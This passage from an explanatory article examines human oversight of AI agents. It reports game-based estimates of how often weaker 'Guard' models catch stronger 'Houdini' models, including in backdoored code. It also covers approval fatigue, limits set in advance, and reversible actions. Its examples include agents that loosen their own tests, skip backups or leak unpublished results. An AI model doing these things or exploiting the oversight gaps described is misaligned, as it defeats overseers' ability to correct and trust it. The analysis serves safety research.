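The researchers then estimated how well a weak Guard could oversee a Houdini with a general rating 400 points higher. At that gap, the stronger model would be expected to score about 91% in a direct comparison. The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next.

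| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

The debate result is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge guessing between two sides would be right half the time. *Wargames* shows that improving faster than Houdinis isn't enough for Guards if the game starts out favouring the Houdinis.

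Adding intermediate overseers helps only up to a point, because every step has to succeed. Suppose the general gap is 500 points, the Houdini starts 300 points ahead in the game itself, and both sides gain one point in the game for each point of general ability. Engels and colleagues' formula then gives these results:

| Oversight steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
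|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 61% | 14% |
| 10 | 70% | 3% |

With two steps, each Guard faces an opponent much closer to its own level, which more than makes up for needing two wins. With ten steps, each contest favours the Guard, but the Guards are very unlikely to win all ten.

The percentages are a rough guide to what would happen with a human overseer, because the Guards were models and pretending to escape in a story differs from escaping. In *Backdoor Code*, even the best Houdinis barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards, so the 10.0% presumably depends on extending the fitted lines to stronger models. Better Houdinis succeeded more often in that game because more of their programs worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

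The study also measures general ability, and lookahead is only one part of that. A Guard may miss a backdoor because it is bad at reading code. *Backdoor Code* still resembles the problem of delayed consequences, because the program behaves correctly until it receives the chosen input.

### A checkpoint at every step

If a person can't follow a long plan, the agent can stop more often and ask them to approve a shorter one. Each decision then requires no more foresight than the person has, which is only a few moves even in a simple board game. As in MONA's training, how long each step should be depends on how much damage one step can do.

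Frequent checkpoints take up a lot of the overseer's time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If it handles 40 an hour and the leader takes a minute over each, she spends 40 minutes of every hour approving its work and might as well answer many of the messages herself.

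People who approve this often may also stop paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) goes further and argues that overseeing an agent wears away the abilities that oversight requires. It builds on the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

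Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of "approval fatigue", in which users of agents keep accepting requests without considering them. They also cite research showing that experienced programmers who oversee coding agents often treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Such an overseer would not catch an agent that had loosened its own tests. In another study they cite, people who wrote essays with the help of a language model showed weaker connectivity in recordings of their brain activity.

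Much of this evidence is indirect. The essay study concerned writers rather than overseers, and a change in brain activity doesn't show that someone would miss a dangerous action. Some of the reports about fatigue come from programmers describing their own experience. A more direct test would be to plant errors in the agents' work over several months and count how many the same overseers catch.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and its user has to keep track of a whole plan as it unfolds. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. People may still adapt somewhat, but an overseer who learns to check day-long tasks may soon face tasks that take weeks.

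Approvals from tired overseers can also affect later models. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to accept, which gives overseers even less reason to look closely. Something similar happened with the shopping chatbot's ratings, but here the raters may get worse over time.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to keep overseers alert. An overseer could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, take regular breaks, or do some of the work without AI to stay in practice. Their employer could also plant known errors to test whether the overseer still notices them, though measuring the detection rate well takes many errors. If an overseer catches 14 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 46% to 88%. Such tests are also workplace surveillance,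 and users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

Another suggestion is for the agent to finish a unit of work and present all the changes at once. The overseer is interrupted less often and can see how the changes fit together. But an overseer who groups too many steps into one batch will again be approving more than they can follow.

### Limits set in advance

A person can also set limits beforehand and leave the agent to work within them. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, its user sets rules, constraints and values, and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards, the user inspects what the agent did and why, then revises the instructions for next time.

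The research-group leader might have one rule that forbids the agent from sending unpublished results outside the group and another that requires it to ask before replying to a journalist. These rules work even if she can't follow the agent's plan, because they apply no matter how many steps it has.

Managers have long controlled their staff in a similar way, but they can rely on shared experience. A human secretary probably knows that a draft paper is confidential, and the employer can ask whether they understand why. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent lacks this shared experience, so its user has to state the broader reasons. They illustrate the danger with a self-driving car that responds perfectly to each pedestrian and traffic light but fails to respect the passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly.

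Baum and colleagues list four points at which this kind of oversight can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the example, the leader may forget a rule, the system may turn her rule into the wrong instruction, the agent may break the rule, or she may miss the breach when she reviews the records.

The main drawback is that the user must think earlier about what kinds of harm the agent might cause, though they don't have to predict its path. Harm that builds up from permitted actions is especially easy to miss. Suppose an agent allowed to decline unimportant meetings turns down the same collaborator nine times in three months. Each refusal is within the rules, but together they may end the collaboration. A rule that counts refusals would catch this, if the user had thought of it.

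In Baum and colleagues' account, setting limits also leaves the user answerable for the agent's conduct, even when the user is not at fault, because the user had the chance to take precautions. Baum and colleagues present anticipatory oversight as an addition to real-time intervention, since the limits specify when a person must step in.

### Keeping actions reversible

An overseer who can't predict the plan or the kinds of harm it might cause can still require that the agent's actions be easy to undo. For example, the agent can edit a copy of a database instead of the original, or leave its emails in an outbox for an hour. The overseer then waits to see the effects before making the changes permanent.

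This works only if the option to undo lasts longer than the harm takes to appear. If someone notices lost data after five days but backups expire after four, the backups are useless. Waiting also delays the work, and undoing an action becomes more disruptive as time passes. At 40 items an hour, the correspondence agent handles 1,600 in a 40-hour week. If the leader finds on Friday that the agent misread her calendar on Monday, she may have to revisit hundreds of later replies.

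Some actions can't be undone. Mitchell and colleagues mention agents that leak private data or make unauthorised payments. A bank may be able to recover a payment, but nobody can make an unpublished result secret again once a journalist has seen it.

The three approaches miss different kinds of harm, as the table shows for the correspondence agent and the programming agent from earlier.

| Harm | Checkpoint at each step | Limit set in advance | Reversible actions |
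|---|---|---|---|
| The agent skips a backup | Helps if the person realises that the backup matters | Helps if a rule requires backups | No help, because the backup was the means of undoing the loss |
| The agent loosens its own tests | No help if the change looks like a tidy-up | Helps if the agent may not edit its tests | Helps if someone finds the faulty code before people rely on it |
| The agent emails unpublished results to a journalist | Helps if the person reads the email properly | Helps if a rule forbids it | Helps only until the email leaves the outbox |
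| The agent keeps declining the same collaborator | Little help, because each refusal looks reasonable | Helps if a rule counts refusals | Helps if the collaborator is still willing to meet |

An overseer can let the agent take reversible actions freely, require approval for the rest, and never allow it to touch backups or logs. If only two of the correspondence agent's 40 hourly items then need approval, the leader could spend ten minutes on each, which would take 20 minutes instead of the 40 she would need to give every item one minute.

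The difficulty is deciding which actions are reversible. This also takes foresight, because an action that is easy to undo now may be impossible to undo once others have built on it.
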